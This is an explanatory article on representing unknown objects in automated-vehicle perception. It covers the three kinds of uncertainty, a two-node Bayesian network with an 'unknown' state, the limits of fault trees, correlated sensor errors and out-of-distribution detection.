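# Modelling unknown objects in machine perception: an explicit state for things outside the known classes

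## Known classes, the open world and three kinds of uncertainty

A perception system is the part of an automated machine that turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a car ahead and a pedestrian at the kerb. Most perception systems sort objects into classes that their designers fixed in advance. The world also contains objects outside those classes, and the designers cannot name all of them beforehand. Modelling unknown objects means representing them explicitly, first in the designers' description of the world and then, where possible, in the running system's output. Most of the literature concerns automated driving. In that field, Gansch and Adee (2023), two Bosch researchers, stated the idea compactly in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, which they first presented in 2020.

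### From sensor to class label

An automated vehicle typically carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software, much of it trained on data, combines the raw signals into a list of objects that the vehicle uses to plan its path. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three ways this list can be wrong. It may underestimate a road user's speed (state uncertainty), omit the road user (existence uncertainty), or label a pedestrian as a cyclist (classification uncertainty). This last error is a misclassification between two known classes. If an object belongs to no known class, every available label is wrong.

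The list of classes is the system's taxonomy. Take a taxonomy with two entries, car and pedestrian. For each object, a neural network computes one raw score z per class, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe this as the most common way to estimate class probabilities. For the car it reads:

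p(car) = exp(z_car) / (exp(z_car) + exp(z_pedestrian))

The formula for the pedestrian has the same denominator, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0.5 give the car a probability of 0.82 and the pedestrian 0.18. Scores of −3 and −4.5 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. The lower scores might indicate that the image fits neither class, but that information is lost. An image of a kangaroo therefore still gets probabilities for car and pedestrian that add up to 1. Even a split of 0.5 and 0.5 wouldn't show that the object is unknown, because a badly lit pedestrian could produce it too.

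A detector must find objects as well as label them, so it can also miss an object entirely. Its designers set a confidence threshold, and the detector discards every candidate below it. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on testing detectors with unfamiliar objects, a detector either gives an object outside the known classes a known label with a score above the threshold or leaves it out of the output. Leaving it out can be more dangerous, since the object list then contains nothing to make a vehicle brake.

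The closed-set assumption, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls it in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is that the data contain a pre-defined set of classes and that no others exist. The open-set assumption is that examples from an unlimited number of other classes can also appear once the system is running, and a good model would recognise these as unknown. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) points out that object detection had its great successes under the closed-set assumption, while real environments are open. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), for example, describes driverless cars in 15 US cities that keep running into situations they are not prepared for, though a situation can be new without containing a new kind of object.

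### What designers have to write down

Hoss and colleagues use "world model" for the object list that the vehicle computes as it drives. For studying unknown objects, the more useful meaning is the designers' explicit description of what exists in the operating environment and how often it occurs. An unknown state in this description is a value of the true object's class that stands for everything outside the taxonomy. An unknown output is a result from the running classifier or detector indicating that an object belongs to no known class, and designers can include either the state or the output without the other.

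The description must be limited to the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and traffic, for which engineers intend the system. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which allows drivers to take their eyes off the road, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, according to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). This narrow domain excludes most prams and playground balls, but engineers still cannot list every object the car might meet, because a deer or a lost mattress can end up on any motorway.

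Designers learn what their description must contain from domain analysis, the study of the operating environment. Gansch and Adee treat development as a control loop in which the developing organisation controls the vehicle in its environment. The organisation observes through domain analysis and acts through implementation, and prototypes and field observation lead to further iterations. Gansch and Adee also apply a theorem from cybernetics, associated with W. Ross Ashby, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. On this view, if domain analysis misses an object, the organisation's model is defective before any classifier is at fault.

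### Two planets and an unsuspected third

Gansch and Adee use an imagined universe of only two planets to separate the ways in which a model can fall short. Each planet is so uniform that a modeller can treat it as a point mass. A deterministic model of this universe uses Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions and velocities to calculate every later state. A probabilistic model leaves the laws aside and uses repeated records of the planets' positions to estimate the probability of finding a planet in any given region of space. Both models are legitimate, but the deterministic one suits calculating a satellite's path, while the probabilistic one suits estimating the chance of a meteor impact.

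**Aleatory uncertainty** is the randomness that remains within a chosen probabilistic model, so whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory depends on the model. Even when its probabilities are known perfectly, the position model gives only the chance that a planet is in some region now. More observations do not reduce this uncertainty, but a different model might. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss. People normally treat the toss as random, but an observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance.

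**Epistemic uncertainty** is lack of knowledge about quantities that the model already contains. Suppose the planets' mass is unevenly distributed. Newton's laws still hold, but the point-mass calculation is slightly inaccurate. A better calculation would add up the attraction over the whole of each body, but this requires the actual distribution of mass, which may be unavailable. Similarly, in the probabilistic model, probabilities estimated from a finite number of observations differ from the true ones, though the gap tends to narrow as observations accumulate. In both cases the modeller can say what is missing, which is why this kind of uncertainty is called a "known unknown".

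Then one day the planets move in a way that contradicts both models, because a third planet that nobody suspected is pulling on them. Before that day, the modeller already faced **ontological uncertainty**, the possibility that something relevant exists but is missing from the model. Measuring the two known masses more precisely would not have added the third planet to the model, so the modeller has to rebuild it with three bodies.

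As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee assign a model's accuracy to epistemic uncertainty and its correctness to ontological uncertainty. They add a subjective test, the degree of surprise at newly observed behaviour, and suggest expressing it mathematically as conditional entropy, which is roughly the information about the system still missing once the model is given. But they also use conditional entropy to characterise epistemic uncertainty, so it measures the whole shortfall of a model without dividing it into kinds. They concede that the boundary is blurred. In their example, a small deviation in an orbit could come from a lumpy planet or from a distant third planet, and at first the deviation looks the same in both cases.

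### Two kinds or three

Much of machine learning uses only two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic, and treats unseen objects as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Feng and colleagues expect a detector to show high epistemic uncertainty for an object absent from its training data, and high aleatoric uncertainty for a distant object that returns only a few lidar points. Valdenegro-Toro likewise lists gaps in class coverage among the causes of epistemic uncertainty. This may be partly because epistemic uncertainty is loosely defined. Researchers often treat it as "everything else", as *Position* (2026) notes, so a missing class falls into it by default.

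The advantage of the two-kind usage is that a single estimate of risk can include both kinds of uncertainty. Werling and colleagues write that telling the two apart can be hard but is not crucial, because probability theory accounts for both. They illustrate this with a vehicle that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the limited sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so even the sensor with no misses has an estimate above zero. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete vehicle as a black box would take about 100,000 consecutive successful stops to support the same figure.

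That is a large reduction, and it produces a number that can inform a release decision. But the number is only valid if the sample is representative. It describes encounters like those in the sample, so it leaves out any kind of road user that nobody thought to include, however long the sampling goes on.

Distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty helps identify the right remedy. For Gansch and Adee, epistemic uncertainty calls for more observation and refinement of the existing perception model, whereas ontological uncertainty calls for a more thorough domain analysis and an extension of the model. For example, ten thousand more images of cars and pedestrians may make the estimated error rates for those classes more precise, but they will not add a new class to the model.

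In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) apply the term "ontological uncertainty" to safety arguments. They place this uncertainty at a level where it can no longer be reliably quantified, and hold that only an external perspective, with other knowledge of the system and its environment, can resolve it. They connect this with ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any fault in hardware or software, which calls for developers to turn unknown triggers of hazardous behaviour into known ones. Their view is somewhat at odds with the practice of Gansch and Adee, who assign a probability to unknown objects in a small network of cars and pedestrians.

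A result from within machine learning narrows the disagreement between the camps. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the field's usual definition of epistemic uncertainty (the part that more training data removes) contradicts its usual measure (the information that a hidden variable carries about the answer). The proof uses a hidden fair coin. All training examples come from one region, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin, but the model must predict the label in a second region, where it equals the coin. The uncertainty about that label stays at one bit however many examples come from the first region, while a single example from the second removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

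This gives much of the practical advice in Gansch and Adee's division without needing their third term, but not all of it. Young's model includes the hidden coin from the start, with a probability of one half for each side, whereas nobody had included the third planet in a model. Collecting data from elsewhere requires some idea of where to look.

The two-kind scheme is also not settled among those who use it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two concepts are too few for the many that researchers need to define, and *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) finds some work that already treats a shift in the data as a separate source of uncertainty. A third term would be of practical use in perception because an engineer who reads "epistemic" as "collect more data" may spend years collecting the wrong data.

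### Kangaroos and electric scooters

Volvo's trouble with kangaroos, the best-known example from the road, came from the way its software estimated distance. The company had built large-animal detection into its cars because of Sweden's moose (World Economic Forum, 2017). The software worked out an animal's distance from where it appeared to stand on the road. The Drive explained that tests with moose hid the weakness in this method because moose stay roughly level with the ground. David Pickett of Volvo Australia said, in remarks carried by Just Auto, that a kangaroo "actually looks like it's further away" when it is in the air and looks closer when it lands.

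Gansch and Adee cite the kangaroo problem in connection with the long tail of rare events, and they consider ontological uncertainty the main contributor to that tail. The term fits this case because the model did not include an animal with its feet off the ground. Volvo already knew about kangaroos, since it had been testing cars in a nature reserve in Canberra since late 2015. In the terms of Hoss and colleagues, the error concerned the object's state, namely its distance, and adding a "kangaroo" class would not by itself have corrected it. Once the engineers understood the fault, the size of the distance error became an epistemic question, which they could answer by measurement.

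Electric scooters are a clearer example of a missing class. Shared stand-up scooters spread through many cities within a few years in the late 2010s. For a taxonomy of cars, cyclists and pedestrians drawn up before then, the uncertainty was ontological, and no test drive could have measured an error rate for vehicles that were not yet on the streets. A rider has the outline of a pedestrian but moves at roughly the speed of a bicycle, so the label "pedestrian" suggests the wrong motion. If designers add a scooter class but have only a few hundred images of it, the uncertainty about its error rate is epistemic. Even with plenty of images, there is still aleatory uncertainty about when the next scooter will appear.

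The answer also depends on whose model it is. Feng and colleagues mention the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. A team that has studied only European streets may not suspect that such a vehicle exists.

### Four means of coping

Gansch and Adee sort the countermeasures into four groups, modelled on an older scheme for handling faults in computer systems. Prevention avoids the uncertainty through simpler architectures or a narrower operational design domain. Removal reduces it through safety analysis during development and field observation after release. Tolerance keeps the system safe despite it, with redundant sensors or components that can detect their own uncertainty. Forecasting estimates how much remains, which informs the decision to release a product. They would put prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary, but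 they do not expect prevention and removal to suffice in an open environment. They also expect little from tolerance against ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only the knowledge they have, and they consider removal during use more suitable. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, likewise hold that uncertainty about the open world never disappears entirely. They ask developers to monitor vehicles in the field, re-examine the risk when a design assumption fails and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

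## Adding an unknown state to the model of the world

Gansch and Adee treat safety analysis as one way to remove uncertainty, and they demonstrate it on a Bayesian network with two nodes, about the smallest model that can contain an unknown object. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a random variable and each arrow runs from a parent to a child whose probabilities depend on the parent's value. Here, one node is the true object in front of the vehicle, and the other is the label that a camera and a trained classifier give it. The designers use the network for their own calculations, and the vehicle does not need to run it.

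### Three kinds of object, four columns

The classifier in the example has only two classes, car and pedestrian. The designers suspect that other things will appear on the road, so they add a third possible value for the true object, "unknown". They assign a probability of 0.6 to car, 0.3 to pedestrian and 0.1 to unknown. These numbers are illustrative, and estimating the probability of unknown for a real system is a separate problem.

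The arrow runs from the object to the label, because the object brings the label about. The label node therefore needs a conditional probability table, with one row for each true object and one column for each result. Gansch and Adee fill it in as follows (the row totals are an addition):

| True object | car | pedestrian | car/pedestrian | none | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
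| pedestrian | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each entry is the probability of a label given the object. The running text of the paper mistakenly reverses this to the probability of the parent given the child, but the table caption is correct. Adee (2023) also states it correctly in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method further.

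"Unknown" heads a row of the table, not a column, because it describes what is on the road and is not one of the classifier's possible outputs. The closest output is "none", which Gansch and Adee do not define further. It could mean that the classifier examined something and rejected both labels, or that it produced nothing at all. The distinction does not affect the probabilities, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether the vehicle should brake.

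The column "car/pedestrian" holds probability that the analysts cannot divide between the two labels because they do not know the classifier's performance well enough. It is not a classifier output either. A true car gets the label "car" with a probability of at least 0.90, and a further 0.05 is split between "car" and "pedestrian" in an unknown proportion. The probability of labelling a car correctly therefore lies between 0.90 and 0.95, and the probability of labelling it "pedestrian" lies between 0.005 and 0.055. More test drives would narrow both ranges. Evidence theory has formulas for such undivided probability, called belief and plausibility, but ordinary arithmetic is enough for a table this small.

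The same reading applies to the two zeros in the bottom row. The classifier may still mistake an unknown object for a car. It gives one unknown object in five a known label, but the analysts don't know whether that label is "car" or "pedestrian". Anyone who read "car/pedestrian" as a real output would conclude that the label "car" rules out an unknown object, which is nearly the opposite of what the table is for.

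So the table represents all three kinds of uncertainty: aleatory in the probabilities of meeting each object, epistemic in the undivided column, and ontological in the extra row.

### From the label back to the object

The table runs from object to label, while an engineer who studies a recorded drive often needs the reverse. Out of 10,000 objects, the model expects 6,000 cars, 3,000 pedestrians and 1,000 unknown objects. The classifier answers "none" for 270 of the cars, 135 of the pedestrians and 700 of the unknown objects, which makes 1,105 answers of "none". In probabilities:

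P(none) = 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105

P(unknown | none) = (0.1 × 0.7) / 0.1105 = 0.63

When the classifier outputs "none", the probability that the object is unknown rises from 10% to 63%. The remaining 37% is the probability that it is a car or pedestrian that the classifier failed to label.

The strength of this inference depends heavily on how common unknown objects are. "None" is about sixteen times as likely for an unknown object as for a known one (0.7 against 0.045), however common unknown objects are. But if only one object in a hundred is unknown, with cars still twice as common as pedestrians, the 63% falls to 14%. At one in a thousand it is 1.5%, and nearly every "none" is then a missed car or pedestrian. The 63% also rests on the unstated assumption that an object is present, because the network has no value for an empty road. An engineer with annotated recordings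 can check this assumption, but a moving vehicle often cannot.

For the labels "car" and "pedestrian" the undivided column allows only a range. Take the label "car". Cars and pedestrians contribute at least 0.54 + 0.0015 = 0.5415 to its probability. Unknown objects contribute somewhere between nothing and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If all their undivided weight goes to "pedestrian", a "car" label never hides an unknown object. In the worst case all of it goes to "car", while the undivided weight of the real cars and pedestrians goes to "pedestrian":

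P(unknown | label car) ≤ 0.02 / (0.5415 + 0.02) = 3.6%

The same steps for the label "pedestrian" start from 0.003 + 0.27 = 0.273 and give an upper limit of 0.02 / 0.293, or 6.8%. The limit is higher because pedestrians are rarer than cars, so the same number of unknown objects makes up a larger share of the objects with that label. The two labels cannot both reach their limits at once, because each limit counts the full 0.02.

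### The row that adds up to 0.9

Given some true object, the classifier must produce one of the listed results, so every row should add up to 1. The bottom row adds up to 0.9. The slip is in the preprint and also in the conference proceedings where Gansch and Adee published the paper. It looks like an oversight and not a hidden fifth result, because every row of the comparable table in Adee's thesis adds up to 1. Nothing in the paper settles where the missing 0.1 belongs. The consequences of the plausible repairs are easy to work out:

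| Bottom row | P(unknown given "none") | Upper limit for label "car" | Upper limit for label "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.63 | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Missing 0.1 added to "none" | 0.66 | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Missing 0.1 added to "car/pedestrian" | 0.63 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Whole row scaled up to 1 | 0.66 | 3.9% | 7.5% |

The inference from "none" hardly changes, but the limits for the known labels can grow by almost half. Those limits matter more for safety, because a vehicle that accepts the label "pedestrian" will also predict that the object moves like a pedestrian. Anyone who reuses the example should state which repair they chose.

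### The same network without the unknown state

If a team leaves out the third row, cars make up two thirds of all objects and pedestrians one third, and the model predicts "none" for 4.5% of objects. On a real road where one object in ten is unknown, the team will count "none" for about 11%. Under its model, the team can only conclude that the classifier misses cars and pedestrians more than twice as often as the tests indicated. It would then naturally collect more images of those two classes, which is the wrong remedy here.

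The smaller model also makes the labels look more trustworthy than they are. Without the unknown state, a "car" label is correct in at least 97.0% of cases, even if the undivided weight is assigned in the least favourable way. With the unknown state, the same calculation gives 93.7%. The classifier's error rates for cars and pedestrians are the same in both calculations.

This seems to be the best argument for the extra row, even when its numbers are guesses. Mismatches between the field data and a model with this row can still be informative, whereas the closed model leaves classifier error as the only explanation for any mismatch.

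### What a fault tree would leave out

Safety engineers more often use a fault tree for such an analysis. They start with an undesired top event, such as "the vehicle has no correct label for the object", and break it down into causes until they reach basic events, which they do not decompose further. AND and OR gates connect the levels, and every event either happens or does not.

A team could add "unknown object present" to the fault tree as a basic event with a probability of 0.1, but an ordinary OR gate would then count every unknown object as a failure. In the network, most unknown objects lead to "none", which may be the best available answer, and a minority get a false label. To distinguish these outcomes, a fault tree would need separate top events and more basic events for the classifier's reaction. Gansch and Adee also object that a fault tree describes only failures, so it can't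 include the 0.9 probability that a car is labelled correctly, and that its gates make each effect certain once its causes occur.

Adee adds that fault trees treat basic events as independent, although weather and the state of the road surface are clearly related, and that they force continuous quantities such as illumination into two values. Extensions partly address these limitations. Beta factors represent dependence between basic events, and fuzzy fault trees allow vague probabilities. Adee also complains that teams draw the tree once and seldom update it with test data. This concerns teams' habits more than the method, and a team could neglect a Bayesian network in the same way.

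The two methods also work together. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a hazard analysis and a fault tree to find the operating conditions that affect an object detector for automated valet parking. It then combines these conditions with uncertainties from the data and the trained model in a Bayesian network. This network does run in operation, where the system feeds it the currently observed conditions and obtains an expected performance with a variance.

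### One unknown object in front of several sensors

The unknown state becomes more useful when a vehicle has more than one sensor, because the true object is then a common parent of all their outputs. Suppose a second sensor has the same table as the first, and that for any given object the two err independently. A team that looked only at the overall rate of "none" might multiply 0.1105 by itself and expect both sensors to answer "none" for 1.2% of objects. The network gives a different result:

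P(both none) = 0.9 × 0.045² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.051

That is four times as often, and unknown objects account for 96% of these cases. The sensors agree because the same unknown object is in front of both, not because they influence each other.

Other common causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose fog covers 5% of driving time and each sensor then misses half of all cars and pedestrians, while a lower miss rate in clear air keeps the average at 4.5%. If the unknown objects behave as before, their share of the cases where both sensors report "none" drops from 96% to 81%. A network without a node for fog would still give 96%, so its users would look for new kinds of object in some cases that were caused by fog.

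Engineers can find candidates for such nodes in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, where Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) catalogue what can go wrong with cameras, lidar and radar. In their catalogue, rain, snow and dirt on the protective surfaces degrade all three, while fog mainly affects cameras and lidar. They also list combinations, such as a misaligned sensor in fog, and warn that the symptoms may resemble ordinary variation in a scene and escape fault detection.

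Redundant neural networks can share errors even without bad weather. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights. They measured the correlation between the classifiers' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. For two classifiers that each miss 4.5% of objects, independence would imply a joint miss rate of 0.2%, while a correlation of 0.60 implies 2.8%. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero in some runs, but made the individual classifiers worse. Feeding them different views of the same three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively but did not match the performance of independent systems. These were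 small academic datasets with known classes only, so the 0.60 does not carry over to a camera and a radar on a motorway, but it does show that a team has to measure independence.

In the three-sensor example from Werling and colleagues, the failure rate of about 1.1 in 100,000 depends on the sensors failing independently. They assumed independence because camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, and presented this as a first analysis. Their framework has a separate validation step for sensors whose performance is dependent. If just one encounter in 10,000 involved a road user that all three sensors overlook, the failure rate would be about ten times as high.

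### Causal networks, and the state they drop

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) address common causes in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from cause to effect. This lets an analyst calculate what would happen if someone changed a variable, as well as which other variables tend to vary with it.

A small example with weather, brightness and a camera-based detector shows the difference. The detector misses 5.5% of all objects and 4.8% of brightly lit ones. Bright scenes are mostly sunny ones with good visibility, so the lower rate does not show that the vehicle should brighten its images. If brightness were high in all weathers, the miss rate would rise to about 5.9%. Gansch and colleagues compare two corrections to the images. Favouring high brightness raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while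 shifting brightness towards the middle lowers it to 5.39%.

Their main example uses two redundant sensors and invented but realistic data. In the fault tree version, the first sensor is impaired if the object is small (probability 0.2) or largely hidden (0.1), and when impaired it misses the object 5% of the time. The second is impaired if traffic is dense (0.4) and the object is far away (0.3), and when impaired it misses the object 7% of the time. The overall miss rates are therefore 0.014 and 0.0084. Because the tree assumes the sensors fail independently, both miss 0.014 × 0.0084 of objects, or about 1.2 in 10,000.

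The causal network does not assume that the sensors miss objects independently, since dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and also impairs the second. Gansch and colleagues' appendix tables give a combined miss rate of 1.9 in 10,000. Most of the increase over the fault tree's rate comes from slightly higher miss rates for the separate sensors in these tables, and this dependence adds only about 6% to the chance of a joint miss. The shared cause has a larger effect on priorities. Birnbaum importance, which measures how strongly the system's failure probability responds to the probability of a single cause, ranks occlusion third of four conditions in the fault tree and first in the network. Engineers would therefore work on different problems depending on which analysis they used.

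This network does not include the unknown state from the 2020 paper, although the two papers share a first author. The nodes for the sensors and for their combined output have only two values, a miss or a correct detection. The variables for the surroundings are object size, occlusion, traffic density and distance, and no node holds the object's true class. A kangaroo would therefore have the same miss rate as a pedestrian of the same size in the same surroundings. An unknown state could be added, because nodes may have any number of values, but the 2025 paper examines which conditions make the sensors miss objects, and this does not require modelling the class.

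Adee's thesis keeps the unknown state and credits it to the 2020 paper. It also allows "unknown" as a value of child nodes, including one for car detection, so the word can refer to either the cause or the result, depending on the table. The state tends to disappear when a team learns its tables from recordings because, according to the thesis, the data generally have no "unknown" labels, so someone has to add the row by hand.

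### Tables that outgrow the data

The two-node example needs twelve entries. A realistic table also depends on driving conditions and needs a row for every combination of the parents' values. With three kinds of object, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three ranges of distance, the table has 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 rows, or 432 entries with four columns. Each further parent multiplies the number of rows by its number of values. Adding an unknown value to the weather node as well would increase the table to 135 rows.

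Of the original 108 rows, 36 describe unknown objects, for instance an unknown object at dusk in the snow at medium distance. Gansch and colleagues prefer to let experts draw the arrows and to take the probabilities from data, because experts' numerical judgements are prone to bias. No suitable data exist for these 36 rows, so the team has to rely on expert judgement where the experts know least. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that large networks become cumbersome and refer to techniques for filling tables from fewer judgements. A simpler but cruder option is to use a single row for unknown objects in all conditions, which avoids giving separate probabilities for each condition when nobody knows them.

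### One state for very different objects

The bottom row is an average over everything outside the taxonomy, and it may not describe any actual object. In the repaired version, unknown objects get a known label 20% of the time and "none" 80% of the time. This could happen if one unknown object in five is a rider on an electric scooter, whom the classifier always labels a pedestrian, and the rest are mattresses and deer, which it never labels. If the vehicle then moves to a city where half of the unknown objects are scooter riders, the row is wrong, although the classifier is the same and unknown objects still make up 10% of the total. The probability that a "none" comes from an unknown object falls from 0.66 to 0.55, and the upper limit on that probability for the label "pedestrian" rises from 6.8% to 15%. Splitting the unknown state would prevent this, once the designers know which kinds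 of object to separate.

The unknown state also covers only missing classes, not errors in estimating distance like the ones Volvo had with kangaroos. To represent gaps in other parts of the model, a network needs an unknown value in those nodes too, which makes its tables larger.

A mixture of objects also undermines the calculation for two sensors. Assuming that the sensors err independently for any given kind of object, both answer "none" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of unknown objects. That holds if all unknown objects are equally hard to recognise. If both sensors always answer "none" for 70% of unknown objects and never for the other 30%, the share is 70%. If the objects for which each sensor answers "none" overlap as little as possible, it is 40%. The printed row fits all three cases equally well. On a road where one object in ten is unknown, both sensors could therefore answer "none" for four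 to seven unknown objects in every hundred objects they meet.

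## Telling an unknown object from a misclassified known one

The unknown state separates known from unknown objects in the designers' calculations, where they can enter the true object by hand. On the road, a classifier supplies only a label and a confidence. Suppose a classifier whose only classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian labels a pedestrian "cyclist" and a kangaroo "pedestrian". Both labels are wrong and both may have high confidence, so nothing in the object list distinguishes the two errors. The errors still differ in whether a correct label existed, what evidence reveals them, whether more data on the same classes would help, and how to fix them.

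### Four differences

The taxonomy included the correct label for the pedestrian, which a better classifier would have chosen, but it had no correct label for the kangaroo. If one object in ten lies outside the taxonomy and the classifier must assign every object a class from the taxonomy, its accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however well it distinguishes pedestrians from cyclists.

Ordinary testing reveals when a classifier mistakes pedestrians for cyclists. Testers set aside some annotated images, run the classifier on them and count how many pedestrians it labels as cyclists. This method usually misses kangaroos that the classifier labels as pedestrians. Test images tend to come from the same collection as the training images, so kangaroos are likely to be rare in both. If one does appear, an annotator with only three labels to choose from must either skip it or give it a false label. If the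 annotator also chooses "pedestrian", the classifier's error counts as a success. To find the error, someone has to review the recording without being limited to the three labels, or investigate an oddity such as a "pedestrian" travelling at 40 km/h.

More images of pedestrians and cyclists would probably reduce confusion between the two, but there is much less reason to expect them to help with an unknown object such as a kangaroo. The evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, which scores an input by how different it appears from the training data. An input may appear different because it belongs to a new class, but also because of fog or a different camera.

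Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a case where more training data made it harder to detect unfamiliar images. They trained the final layer of a network to sort images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept a probability distribution over many sets of weights that fitted the data, with the usual hope that these sets would give different predictions for unfamiliar images. As the training data grew, the distribution narrowed, and detection deteriorated towards that of a network with a single set of weights. With unlimited data the predictions would no longer differ, even though objects outside the three classes would still exist.

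Higher accuracy on the known classes does not reliably mean better detection of unknown objects. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training methods, and found that accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well they detected outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 54 networks of many designs and found that accuracy and detection rose together up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, on the harder of two test collections, the results varied more and depended partly on what else a network had seen in earlier training. Broader training data can therefore help even where more of the same data does not.

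The remedies depend on Gansch and Adee's distinction between epistemic and ontological uncertainty. Designers can address the misclassified pedestrian, an epistemic case, with better training and a measured error rate. The kangaroo is an ontological case and needs a larger taxonomy, or at least a way for the system to report that no label fits. But whether a case is ontological depends on the taxonomy. Once the designers add a "kangaroo" class, the next kangaroo labelled "pedestrian" is an ordinary misclassification.

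### Doubt about which label, doubt about any label

Low confidence is not a reliable sign that an object is unknown, because softmax probabilities can reflect doubt about which known label applies, but not doubt about whether any of them does. Suppose a classifier gives a woman pushing a bicycle probabilities of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist, and gives an upright kangaroo 0.97 for pedestrian. A rule that treats every low-confidence object as unknown would flag the woman and miss the kangaroo. Li, Lu and colleagues call the two kinds of doubt label uncertainty and out-of-distribution uncertainty, and argue that confidence-based detectors wrongly use the first to measure the second.

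Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, has the same weakness, because a badly blurred pedestrian can already produce the maximum value. Measuring disagreement among several networks does not remove this limit. *Position* proves that disagreement among M networks can add at most log M to the entropy, and that it adds nothing if all the networks make the same confident mistake. Its experiment used five networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and a test set in which 20% of the images showed house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high entropy, but so did many valid photographs, so rejecting the house numbers meant rejecting those too. Disagreement between the networks, which is supposed to indicate unfamiliar input, ranked the images worse than plain softmax confidence did.

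### How researchers score a detector

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unknown objects the detector flags against the share of known objects it flags by mistake, as its threshold varies. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines the area as the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, which here means that an unknown object scores higher than a known one.

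Suppose a detector gives two kangaroos outlier scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two pedestrians 0.5 and 0.1. The kangaroo has the higher score in three of the four kangaroo-pedestrian pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unknown objects are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms on a road where unknown objects are rare.

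### Dogs that resemble cats

Besides confidence, a detector can use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, using the Mahalanobis distance as the outlier score. This distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how widely features vary in each direction. The AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

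The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The network had only needed to separate cats from airplanes and trucks. Fur and legs would be enough for that, and dogs have both. Similarly, a classifier that separates pedestrians from cars and cyclists may rely on an upright shape without wheels, which would also fit a kangaroo.

A better distance formula might still have found some difference. To estimate how well any such formula could do, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody can collect examples of objects that nobody has thought of. They applied the oracle to four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and it still made errors on the harder sets of unknown images. Even with a much larger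 network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on photographs from other ImageNet-style classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, but that is slightly too strong, because a non-linear oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the task. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best separated known from unknown images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unknown images to choose those combinations, and combinations that worked well for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others.

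### Ambiguous pictures and confident errors

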